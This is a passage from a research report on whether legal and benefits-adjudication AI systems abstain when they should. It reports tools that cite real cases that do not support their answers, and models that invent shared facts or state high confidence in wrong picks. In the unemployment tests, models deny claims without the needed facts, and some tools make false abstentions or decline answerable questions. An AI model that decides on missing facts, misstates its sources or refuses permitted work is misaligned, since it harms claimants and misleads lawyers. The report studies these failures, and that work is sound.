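| GPT-4 | 98 (48.5%) | 17 (8.4%) | 87 (43.1%) | 185/202 = 91.6% | 87/185 = 47.0% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had different error rates, even though each hallucinated on 34 questions. Lexis+ AI also gave 131 accurate answers, while Ask Practical Law AI gave 40. Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were therefore hallucinations, about the same share as GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI declined the most questions, but it was no more reliable when it answered. With only 74 answers, its error rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, but it is still well above Lexis+ AI's.

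These figures slightly understate coverage, because the incomplete group includes correct answers without citations. If half of Ask Practical Law AI's 128 incomplete responses were correct but uncited, its selective error rate would be 34 in 138, or 25%. That seems unlikely, since Magesh and colleagues compared only the direct responses and found that neither Thomson Reuters tool was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI had a significantly lower error rate than both.

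GPT-4 answered a high share of the questions partly because it was prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Without that instruction, it might have declined more questions and perhaps made fewer errors.

### Declining often and declining the right questions

If a tool declines questions at random, its hallucination rate over all questions falls, but its selective error rate (the share of its answers that are wrong) stays the same. For example, a tool that would get 46% of all questions wrong and declines two thirds of them at random is still wrong in 46% of its answers.

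Nobody knows how Ask Practical Law AI would have answered the questions it declined, but its results by type of question give some idea. It did well on well-established legal rules, answering 19 of 20 questions and hallucinating on two. On splits between federal appeals courts, it answered 8 of 19 questions and hallucinated on 7 of the 8. It answered three questions about the local rules of federal trial courts and hallucinated on all three. It most needed to abstain in these last two areas, and although it declined more than half of the questions in them, it hallucinated on 10 of the 11 it answered.

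GPT-4's results allow a rough check on whether the tool at least kept to easier types of question. Applying GPT-4's selective error rate on each type to the 74 questions Ask Practical Law AI answered gives about 31 expected errors, against the 34 it made. For the 165 questions Lexis+ AI answered, the same method gives about 74 expected errors, and Lexis+ AI made 34. Lexis+ AI's advantage therefore did not come from avoiding the types of question that GPT-4 found hard. (Most types had only 10 or 20 questions, so these are loose estimates, and they cannot show whether a tool picked well within a type.)

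Ask Practical Law AI's refusals probably reflect gaps in its library more than low confidence. It searched only articles and guides by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, with no general database of cases or statutes. It gave incomplete responses to all 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, and to all ten about the year of a decision. This is reasonable for a tool without those records, but its refusals are a poor guide to its reliability because an article on roughly the right subject was enough for it to produce an answer.

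Westlaw's tool had the records, but oddly it gave incomplete responses to 18 of the 20 questions about a case's year or author, which a lawyer can settle by opening the case. It declined less often on questions based on issues the Supreme Court had decided, answering 29 of 30, but 14 of those answers were hallucinations. A wrong statement of a legal standard can take an hour of reading to check.

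GPT-4, which had no database, did best on the false-premise questions, with 20 of 22 responses accurate. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw each gave 16 accurate responses, and Lexis+ AI described the work of the fictional Judge Wilgarten both times. Ask Practical Law AI gave 20 incomplete responses and one accurate one. Grading those 20 as incomplete is harsh, because a refusal does little damage when the case does not exist, and a stock refusal can be worded almost like a report that nothing was found. Counting them all as accurate would lower the tool's selective error rate to 34 in 94, or 36%, still much higher than Lexis+ AI's.

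### Real citations behind wrong answers

Users of these tools see an answer with links to its sources. A working link proves that the document exists, but not that it supports the sentence beside it, that it is still good law, or that it applies in the user's state.

Lexis+ AI, for example, cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a new Missouri law made unauthorised sleeping on state land a misdemeanour. The case is real and discusses the law, but in it the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study for a general audience, suggests that such citations may be worse than invented cases because they invite undue trust.

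Magesh and colleagues describe no confidence score in any of the three tools, though each listed the documents it had retrieved. The closest thing to a warning was the publishers' older system of symbols, which show whether a case is still good law but not whether the tool's answer is correct. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave "undue burden" as the standard by which courts judge abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022. The case it linked to carried a positive symbol because that case had not been overturned, but the passage the tool relied on described a precedent that had been overturned.

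The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without giving a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the answer and suppressed any case with a red flag. If so, users never saw the flag, which was a reason to doubt the claim. The tool should have abstained because of the flag, or at least shown it.

Declining whenever a search finds nothing useful would prevent only some of these errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the documents themselves seemed relevant. In those cases the search gives no cause for alarm, and the tool would need some check on whether the answer follows from the text. (The same gap appears when the documents are right and a fact about the person is missing.)

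### Evaluations since 2024

No public evaluation since then appears to report both coverage and a selective error rate for the two market leaders' research assistants. The closest is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT and three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about United States law, and later discarded one question. All four scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, with ChatGPT at 80%.

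Vals AI counts failures to answer. Alexi reported that it could not find the right documents on 2 questions, and Midpage and ChatGPT each did so on 8. Technical faults prevented Counsel Stack from responding to 4 questions and Midpage from responding to 3. If all of these count as unanswered, Midpage answered about 94% of the questions and the other three answered 96% to 99%. These rates are far higher than those of the 2024 tools, though the questions were different.

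The published scores are not enough to calculate the selective error rate. Evaluators gave each response 0 to 3 points for accuracy, so a score of 80% is an average that includes partial credit and does not necessarily mean that 20% of answers were wrong. Missing and substantively wrong responses both scored zero. In practice, evaluators treated non-answers unevenly. ChatGPT often said it could not find a judgment, answered from memory anyway, and earned some points. When it declined to give the campaign contribution limits for 2025–2026 and suggested the Federal Election Commission's website, evaluators gave it half a point on average, for reasons Vals AI could not explain. The human lawyers in the study got full marks on that question.

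Vals AI also lets a company withdraw its product before publication. Companies with poor results have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well the field performs. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing.

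*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the market leaders' tools for surveying the law of all fifty states, which are different products from the research assistants of 2024. The 1,647 yes-or-no questions asked whether a given state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance, and the answer key came from a compilation by US Department of Labor attorneys. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. STARA, a research system from the same Stanford group that ran the test, reached 83%.

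The scoring does not distinguish abstentions from "no" answers. Lexis+ AI returned a list of states that had the rule, and the team marked every state missing from the list as a "no". A state could be missing because the tool found no such rule in the statute, because its search failed, or because it was unsure. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules in the answer key, so many of the missing states did have the rule. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong.

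The answer key was also incomplete. When the team checked 181 of STARA's apparent false positives, it found that 135 were rules the government's attorneys had missed. The team checked the commercial tools' apparent false positives on only three topics, and found that 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 and 5 of Westlaw's 47 were correct. The commercial scores are therefore somewhat too low, but most of the Westlaw errors the team checked were real.

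A smaller comparison shows that a state's absence from an answer meant little. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 of the questions again, but about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times and was wrong on seven. The repeated-answer method would have assigned the highest possible confidence to all of its answers, including the seven wrong ones.

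## Deciding unemployment claims when facts are missing

Even a system that retrieves the right statute can't decide an unemployment claim when a decisive fact about the claimant is missing, which happens often. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe how Colorado handles this in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. A person files a claim explaining why they left a job, the state asks the employer for its account, and an adjudicator compares the two. If the accounts conflict or omit something the law requires, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. The right response to a missing fact is deferral, a form of abstention in which the decision waits until someone has asked for that fact.

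Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was not a language model, to flag 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the Detroit Free Press obtained records pointing to a fault in importing data, which meant the system often flagged people for fraud without all the information it needed.

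The 93% figure probably overstates the error rate for all the accusations. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in a further review of about 28,000 cases, the agency had so far reversed 47.5%. If the two reviews covered different cases and the 47.5% rate held to the end, about two thirds of the accusations were wrong. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that there was a $20 million settlement.

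### The Colorado questions

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models also decide claims too early. Colorado's labor department gave the Stanford team access to an internal guide listing the facts its adjudicators need for each type of claim. The team wrote 250 questions about resignations, dismissals for misconduct, and other issues such as availability for work. In 44% of the questions, the facts were complete and the right answer was a decision. The team withheld one to four decisive facts from the other 56% (139 questions), so the only right answer was "inconclusive".

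One sample claim came from a worker who had lost a job for using a controlled substance at work without a prescription. Colorado's statute allows benefits in such a case only if the worker declares a substance use disorder to the state and supports the declaration with a medical statement or proof of treatment. A worker who is not yet in an approved programme must also show, within four weeks of the medical statement, that they have registered for one. The models reached the correct decision when the question covered all five requirements the team had identified. When the team withheld one, standard models still ruled on eligibility. If the missing fact were the date of registration, for example, a closer reading of the statute would not settle the claim, because a worker who sent proof in week three could qualify and one who sent it in week six could not.

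Another sample claim has gaps that are easier to miss. An employer permanently cut a worker's hourly pay from $35 to $25 because of budget constraints, and the worker quit within a week. The local rate for the job is $32 to $38, so the cut seems to meet the statutory test of being unreasonable. But the statute also requires the agency to consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, and whether others in similar work agreed to the cut. Under the guide, the worker must also have objected. The question includes none of these facts. The claim is strong if the employer singled out this worker, but much weaker if the whole department accepted the same cut.

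### How the models decided

The team used retrieval-augmented generation to give the same statutes, regulations and guidance to three general models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) and to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. In the first run, the team used a plain prompt that requested a "clear determination" without mentioning that the system could defer. In the second, they gave the three general models detailed instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to assume no unstated facts, and to check each statutory requirement, deadline and threshold. The table gives the share of right answers in both runs.

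| System | Complete, plain prompt | Incomplete, plain prompt | Complete, told to defer | Incomplete, told to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

With the plain prompt, the systems applied the law well when they had the facts, but they correctly deferred on an average of only 15% of incomplete claims. The prompt's request for a clear determination probably made them more likely to decide, so these figures reflect what an agency would get from a careless prompt more than what the models could do.

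A claim with four missing facts should be easier to recognise as incomplete than a claim with one. GPT 5.2 deferred correctly on 70% of the claims with four missing facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so on 7% of the claims with one. Most of the other results on incomplete claims were below 35%. Claims that lack a single fact are the most dangerous, because a busy adjudicator who reads the model's answer is also likely to overlook the missing fact.

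Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete claims, or 68%, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. It apparently treated requirements the question did not mention as unmet. It deferred on about 11 claims and approved roughly a quarter. A wrongful denial costs an unemployed person income, and a wrongful approval creates a debt that the state may try to collect. Over the whole test, between 58% and 61% of Sonnet 4.5's decisions were wrong or premature, depending on how many of its errors on complete claims were deferrals.

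### What happened when models were told to defer

Detailed instructions raised GPT 5.2's accuracy on incomplete claims from 30% to 90% but lowered its accuracy on complete claims from 85% to 68%. Afane and colleagues attribute the drop to greater caution, which would make most of the new errors false abstentions, where the model declines to decide a claim even though it has the facts it needs. They do not report how many of the errors were false abstentions and how many were wrong decisions. A false abstention is less harmful than a wrongful denial, but the claimant may wait weeks while the agency asks for facts it already has.

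Still, the instructions clearly helped GPT 5.2 tell incomplete claims from complete ones, and didn't just make it defer more often. If it had deferred on extra claims at random until it reached 90% accuracy on incomplete claims, its accuracy on complete ones would have fallen to about 12%.

Results from the other two models give little support to a general trade-off. Gemini 3 gained 50 percentage points on incomplete claims and lost two on complete ones, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on both. The instructions also told models to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify, which removed a common distraction. The rest of the evidence for the trade-off also comes from GPT 5.2, the only model on which the team tested five established prompting methods.

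Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning, and tree-of-thoughts has it explore several lines of reasoning. Self-consistency takes the answer that several attempts agree on. In Reflexion, the model criticises and revises its own answer, and in multi-agent debate, several copies of the model argue. The team ran each method with the detailed instructions, then again with an added prompt to identify gaps systematically.

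| Method, using GPT 5.2 | Complete | Incomplete | Complete, with gap prompt | Incomplete, with gap prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 87% | 57% | 74% | 87% |
| Tree-of-thoughts | 81% | 64% | 53% | 96% |
| Self-consistency | 85% | 58% | 72% | 84% |
| Reflexion | 84% | 56% | 50% | 91% |
| Multi-agent debate | 76% | 49% | 50% | 87% |

Without the gap prompt, all five methods did worse on incomplete claims than the detailed instructions alone, which had reached 90%. More reasoning may give a model more opportunities to fill a gap with an assumption. AbstentionBench, a broader test, likewise found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. The self-consistency result is also a reason to be cautious about confidence scores based on agreement, because attempts that all make the same assumption about a missing fact will agree.

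The gap prompt improved results on incomplete claims for all five methods, but accuracy on complete claims dropped to between 50% and 74%. Tree-of-thoughts deferred correctly on 96% of incomplete claims but got barely half of complete claims right.

### The checklist method

Afane and colleagues' own method, Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists (SPEC), requires a list of missing facts before any decision. Legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s did something similar. They encoded a statute as a decision tree and deferred when a required fact was unavailable, but experts had to write the trees by hand, one provision at a time. SPEC has a language model build the list from the agency's guide instead. A planning model first writes instructions to suit the question, and the system then works through five steps:

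1. A retrieval step extracts the relevant statutes, guidance and case law as complete passages, without drawing conclusions.
2. The first agent turns these passages into a checklist of required elements, factors to consider and principles from case law. It does not assess the claim.
3. The second agent compares each item with the facts. It marks an item as satisfied and quotes the supporting passage, or marks it as unaddressed. It then judges whether each unaddressed item is critical or irrelevant to this claim.
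4. The third agent reviews this work. It can reject an item that the second agent marked as satisfied, and it can dismiss a gap if the stated facts reasonably imply the answer or if the gap would not change the outcome.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts it needs.

The agents follow fixed rules about evidence. They accept a stated fact unless another stated fact contradicts it, and they do not treat silence as proof that something did not happen. A comparison needs actual numbers, and a finding about severity needs facts about frequency, extent and intent. The agents treat a disagreement between the claimant and the employer on a decisive point as a critical gap.

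In the pay-cut claim, the second agent could mark the pay-reduction requirement as satisfied and quote the two hourly rates. It would find nothing on whether other workers took the same cut. The third agent might infer from the quick resignation that the worker had not accepted the new rate, but it could not infer how the employer had treated the other workers. SPEC should therefore answer "inconclusive" and suggest asking the employer.

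Afane and colleagues write the set of gaps as

$$G = \{r \in R : r \text{ is not satisfied by the facts } F\}$$

where $R$ is the set of requirements and $F$ the facts in the question. A system should decide only when $G$ is empty. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it includes requirements that the facts show the claimant failed to meet. If the file shows that a worker missed a deadline, the agency can deny the claim without asking anything more. In practice SPEC seems to handle this distinction, since it decided 90% of the ineligible claims correctly.

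With Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right on 89% of complete claims and 89% of incomplete ones, compared with 90% and 44% for the same model given only detailed instructions. Between 13% and 21% of SPEC's decisions were wrong or premature, depending on how many of its errors on complete claims were deferrals. Its accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% whether one fact was missing or four. SPEC deferred more readily with GPT 5.2 and decided more readily with Gemini 3.

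To see which parts of SPEC mattered, the team removed or merged them one at a time.

| Version of SPEC | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89% | 89% |
| Same prompts for every question | 86% | 83% |
| One agent does all three jobs | 83% | 75% |
| No separate checklist agent | 85% | 73% |
| No separate reviewer | 85% | 70% |

Afane and colleagues conclude that the reviewer contributes most. The drop from 89% to 70% without it is large, but the bottom three versions are too close together to rank on 139 incomplete claims. The single-agent version is more informative. It reached 75% on incomplete claims, compared with 44% for Sonnet 4.5 with detailed instructions, so about two thirds of SPEC's improvement remained when one agent did everything. An agency that cannot afford several model calls per claim could still gain a lot from a checklist, though the single agent did somewhat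 worse on complete claims.

### From test questions to real claims

The team created incomplete claims by deleting facts from complete ones, which gives each question a clear answer. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real files are messier. A fact may be present but ambiguous, or the parties may dispute whether it matters. One example is whether the worker in the pay-cut claim objected. The Colorado Industrial Claim Appeals Office's *Law Library* (2019) summarises a decision under which a worker who goes along with a change in working conditions may lose benefits after quitting over it later. But under the same decision, failing to tell the employer about dissatisfaction does not bar an award. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the agency needs to ask if a worker who quit within a week had objected.

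The scoring also counts any "inconclusive" answer on an incomplete claim as correct, even if the system asks for the wrong fact. In practice, that request would delay the claim without supplying the missing fact. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, a test of logic and mathematics problems where models chose the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time, even when they could solve the complete problem.

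There is some evidence that a model can draft useful questions for unemployment claims. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to write follow-up questions for real past claims. In 54% of 90 blind comparisons, the agency's quality reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones the agency had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But adjudicators with the tool wrote no better questions than those without it, and they saved only four seconds on average.

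The same trial suggests that most real claims need more facts, since adjudicators chose to follow up on 87% of them, with or without the tool. Afane and colleagues infer that SPEC's advantage over other methods would be greater in practice than on their test, where 56% of questions were incomplete. This is true of its advantage over models with the plain prompt, but not over GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions. If 87% of claims were incomplete and the accuracy figures stayed the same, GPT 5.2 with those instructions would be right on about 87% of claims and SPEC on 89%. A system that deferred on every claim would also score 87%, so overall accuracy would be little help in choosing which system to buy.

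The 87% figure may not apply to other claims either. The trial involved eight adjudicators and covered only claims that began with a resignation. An undisputed layoff, by contrast, needs little or no follow-up.

SPEC's 89% may be optimistic because the team developed the method alongside the benchmark and describes no separate set of questions for a final test. Others can't repeat the test exactly because the agency's guide isn't public, although the questions are. States without such a detailed guide would have less to build a checklist from.

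### Arguments with no factual basis

Models can fail to follow even a simple rule about when to stop. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write short exchanges of argument about US trade secret law. The plaintiff cites a similar earlier case, the defendant distinguishes it and cites another, and the plaintiff replies. Each case was a list of standard facts, called factors, drawn from a set of 26 that includes "security measures" and "disclosure in negotiations". The models therefore didn't have to look up any law or interpret an ambiguous story.

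Each of the test's 90 sets contained a current case and two precedents. In 30 of the sets, the current case shared no factor with either precedent, which left no basis for an analogy. The prompt required models to output a fixed phrase and stop if they found no common factors. To follow this instruction, a model only had to compare the cases' lists of factors.

GPT-4o stopped in 26 of the 30 sets, Alibaba's QwQ-32B in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 in 7. Llama 3 70B stopped once. Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o mini never did. A few failures may have been graded too harshly, because some models used the wrong words to signal that the task was impossible. These models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such an instruction more reliably.

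Zhang and colleagues also measured hallucination, which they define as attributing a factor to a case that does not have it. All eight models scored above 90% on avoiding this when an argument was possible, and between 85% and 99% when none was. In most of its failures, GPT-4o cited real factors that gave no basis for comparison.

However, an argument can score high even when it rests entirely on invented factors. The score is one minus the ratio of invented factors to real ones, and the three cases had roughly 36 real factors between them. In one example, the DeepSeek model's written reasoning included the rule that it should stop if there were no common factors, but the model then falsely claimed that two factors appeared in both the current case and the precedent. Two such inventions lower the score only to about 94%.

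The study does not report how often models stopped when an argument was possible. In the standard test, GPT-4o can have stopped in at most about 15% of the sets, because it used 85% of the available factors and an answer that stops uses none. GPT-4o mini used only 42%, which shows that a model can leave out much of the relevant material and still never abstain.

### Unsure of the answer or short of facts

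Afane and colleagues argue that when facts are missing, the question of whether the model has enough information to decide comes before calibration. Their results support treating the two questions separately. The models applied Colorado law correctly 84% to 90% of the time when the facts were complete, so ignorance of the law does not explain why they ruled on most of the incomplete claims. However, neither study recorded the models' confidence. It may have been lower on incomplete claims, in which case a confidence threshold would have prevented some of the errors.

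Even a perfectly calibrated probability is not enough for an adjudicator to decide what to do next. Suppose that 70% of workers who quit after a pay cut like the one in the sample qualify. A model that gives "eligible" a probability of 0.7 is then calibrated, but the agency still has to ask how the employer treated everyone else. On another claim, the file may be complete and the model may give 0.7 because it is unclear how a court would read "unreasonable". That claim needs legal research or a senior adjudicator, and more questions to the employer would only delay it. If the uncertainty comes from a missing precedent, another search may find it.

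The law also limits how long a decision can wait. The Colorado appeals office's case summaries include a ruling that the agency need not investigate working conditions at other local employers, because the parties must supply that evidence. SPEC's rule that silence favours neither side therefore fits the start of a claim better than the end. If an employer dismisses a worker and never gives a reason, even after the agency asks, the statute awards the worker full benefits.

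## Choosing a court's holding when the right one is absent

In *Commit or Abstain?*, M. Mikail Demir tested what models do when the options omit the holding a court relied on, meaning the point of law it took from an earlier case. Demir reports that in October 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters on Charlotin's list involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

### A test item with its holding removed

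American judges often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses that gives the cited case's holding. CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from US court opinions, replaces that note with a placeholder. Each excerpt comes with five candidate holdings. One is what the judge wrote, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from other citations.

Demir ran all 5,314 test items in this form, then ran them again with a sixth option, "none of these". In the second run, Demir replaced the correct holding in a random 1,670 items (31%) with a real holding from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. The other 3,644 items kept their correct holding. Demir chose replacements that shared distinctive words with the removed holding. On average, they were about as similar to it as CaseHOLD's own wrong options were (0.28 versus 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1), so odd wording would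 rarely have identified them as replacements.

In one altered item, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks fairer to the appellant in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*, a federal appeals case from 2000. The options concern the following:

- A: suppression of evidence as a Fourth Amendment remedy
- B: remedies for injuries from prison conditions
- C: treating a remedy pursued too late like a claim raised too late
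- D: retroactive benefits as a proper remedy
- E: the remedy when there is no evidence
- F: none of these

The right answer is F, which three of the four decision models chose. All six generative models in the study chose C, which covers the related topics of remedies and lateness but does not address whether a court can add a better remedy afterwards.

Demir acknowledges that this is only one way for authority to be missing. In practice a case may also be overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist.

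### How decision models differ from generative models

*Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of the current decision models, on 15 September 2026. A user sends it a text, a question and a list of options, and it scores all the options in a single pass. It cannot invent a citation, but it has to choose one of the options even if all are wrong, so it can abstain only if the list includes an option such as "none of these" or "I don't know".

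Demir restricted the generative models to answering with the letter of one option, so both kinds of model made one choice per item, but only the decision models supplied probabilities. This technical gap is smaller than it sounds, because developers build decision models on top of language models, whose own probabilities for the option letters can serve the same purpose. The larger difference is that TypeSafe trains Jev's probabilities against actual outcomes instead of human preferences.

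Decision models also return a number labelled "confidence". Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven open models and found that this number is a fixed rescaling of the highest probability, so it adds no information about uncertainty.

### Wrong picks and false abstentions

The table gives each model's accuracy on the original five-option test, then its results with the sixth option. The wrong-pick rate is the share of the 1,670 items without a right holding in which the model still chose a holding. The false abstention rate is the share of the other 3,644 items in which it chose "none of these". Coverage and the selective error rate are derived from Demir's published rates and count any choice of a holding as an answer.

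| Model | Original accuracy | Wrong picks | False abstentions | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 60% | 30% |
| d1-ultra (decision) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 75% | 27% |
| pplx-decider (decision) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 85% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision) | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 81% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78% | 24% |
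| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | 83% | 41% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 92% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 94% | 52% |

When no holding was right, the generative models still picked one in 38% to 86% of items and the decision models in 30% to 61%. Jev made the fewest wrong picks but abstained on 26% of the items that did have a right answer. Demir attributes the difference between the two groups to developers rewarding generative models for answering during training. This can explain only part of the difference, because Gemini made fewer wrong picks than three of the four decision models. OpenAI's decision model was only slightly more cautious than its generative GPT-6 Luna and was less accurate on the original test.

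Jev was less reliable than its low wrong-pick rate suggests. Of the holdings it chose, 30% were wrong (its selective error rate), the same share as for pplx-decider and more than Gemini's 24%. Jev withheld many right answers, and when it chose a holding from a list that included the right one, it was wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 10% for Gemini. If these rates stayed the same, Jev's selective error rate would be lower than pplx-decider's only if the right holding were missing more often than in this test, and it would never be lower than Gemini's.

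Perplexity's pplx-decider seldom ranked "none of these" first, although its probability for that option was the best at separating items without a right holding from items with one (an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.78 for Jev). A user can correct this by making it abstain at a lower probability of "none", which can reduce wrong picks from 56.5% to 42.3% while raising false abstentions from 1.8% to 4.2%. Gemini had fewer wrong picks (37.8%) at the same false abstention rate, but it doesn't provide a probability to adjust.

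Most of the generative models were small, and five of the six cost less than $0.25 per thousand questions. Demir ran each at its lowest reasoning setting other than "none", except GPT-4o mini, which has no such setting. The test therefore shows little about the strongest models of late 2026 or the effect of longer reasoning. On the ordinary task, though, the decision model pplx-decider was about as accurate as Gemini, the best of this group, at 1/55 of the cost.

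Some of that accuracy could come from memory, because CaseHOLD uses public court opinions. When shown only the citation of the missing case, Gemini picked the right holding 74% of the time and pplx-decider 71%, where guessing gives 20%. Replacing every case name and citation with an invented one lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so the models did not depend on recognising the case. But Demir ran these checks only on items that included the right holding, so a model that has memorised *In re Bernal* may still have an advantage in detecting that its holding is missing.

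### Stated confidence on wrong holdings

The generative models in the main test gave no confidence scores. In a pilot on 1,000 random items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. It picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no right one, and its confidence in these wrong picks averaged 91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items.

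The stated confidence was still of some use. When Demir treated every answer below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the level that a decision model's veto achieved. But Demir needed items with known answers to show that this cut-off worked. If GPT-6 Luna had been calibrated, at most one in ten of its answers above 0.90 would have been wrong. With an ECE of 0.29, nobody could assume that. Demir does not report how many right answers the cut-off removed.

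A cut-off that works on one task can also fail on another. *Jev-ToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about what people believe and intend, applied a 0.90 cut-off to Jev's probabilities. On two of its question sets, the cut-off kept about 47% of the answers, but 1.8% of the accepted answers were wrong on one set and 34.9% on the other. A law firm that tunes a cut-off on case holdings therefore can't assume it will work on contracts.

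Larger generative models may state more useful confidence than GPT-6 Luna. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), every answer to which GPT-6 Sol assigned a confidence of at least 0.90 was correct. These answers covered nearly all of the examination questions and 44% of the 52 diagnostic cases, or about 23. This is encouraging, but 23 cases is a small sample, and they were medical, not legal.

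### Combining two models

Demir tested three ways to combine a decision model with a generative one. In the veto policy, the system accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none of these" exceeds a threshold. In the agreement policy, it accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. In the third policy, it saves money by calling the generative model only when the decision model's top probability is too low. Demir set the thresholds on 30% of the items and reported results on the other 3,720.

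Under the agreement policy, any of the three decision models that chose "none of these" in the *Bernal* item would have stopped option C. Across the test, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. Requiring pplx-decider to agree cut this to 9.4% and added only about 1% to the cost. But needless reviews, where a person has to check an item even though the right holding was listed, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, or roughly one more for each wrong citation avoided. Cheaper pairs also did well. For example, GLM 5.3 Flash with pplx-decider cited a wrong holding on 12.8% of items, fewer than Gemini alone, at about a ninth of Gemini's cost.

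The number of needless reviews understates a lawyer's work. When no listed holding is right, the study counts sending the item to a person as correct, but the lawyer still has to find another authority. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the agreement policy leaves 35% to 41% of all items without an accepted holding, compared with 22% for Gemini alone. Because the system then cites fewer cases, the selective error rate falls less than the headline figure does, from about 24% to about 15%.

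Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. With $k$ as that ratio, Demir scores each policy by

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{needless reviews}$$

The table applies this formula to 100 items. The last row, which is not from the paper, is a baseline system that abstains on everything. It never cites a wrong case, but it causes a needless review for each of the 69 items that have a right holding.

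| Policy | Wrong citations | Needless reviews | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21 | 95 | 187 |
| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22 | 60 | 107 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Demir found that when a wrong citation and a needless review counted the same, a decision model alone was nearly as good as any combination with a second model. When a wrong citation counted five times as much, every pair of models did best with some combined policy. At ten times, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of all items to needless review and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. This follows the general rule that a system should need more confidence before answering when errors are more serious.

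Once a wrong citation is about six times as bad as a needless review, the agreement policy does worse than the baseline of a lawyer who looks up every case. Demir knows of no measurement of the real ratio, which would presumably differ between a first draft and an appeal brief. The results also depend on the share of items with no right holding, which was 31%. A research tool that usually retrieves the right case would produce fewer wrong citations for the second model to catch.

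### Training a local model on Jev's probabilities

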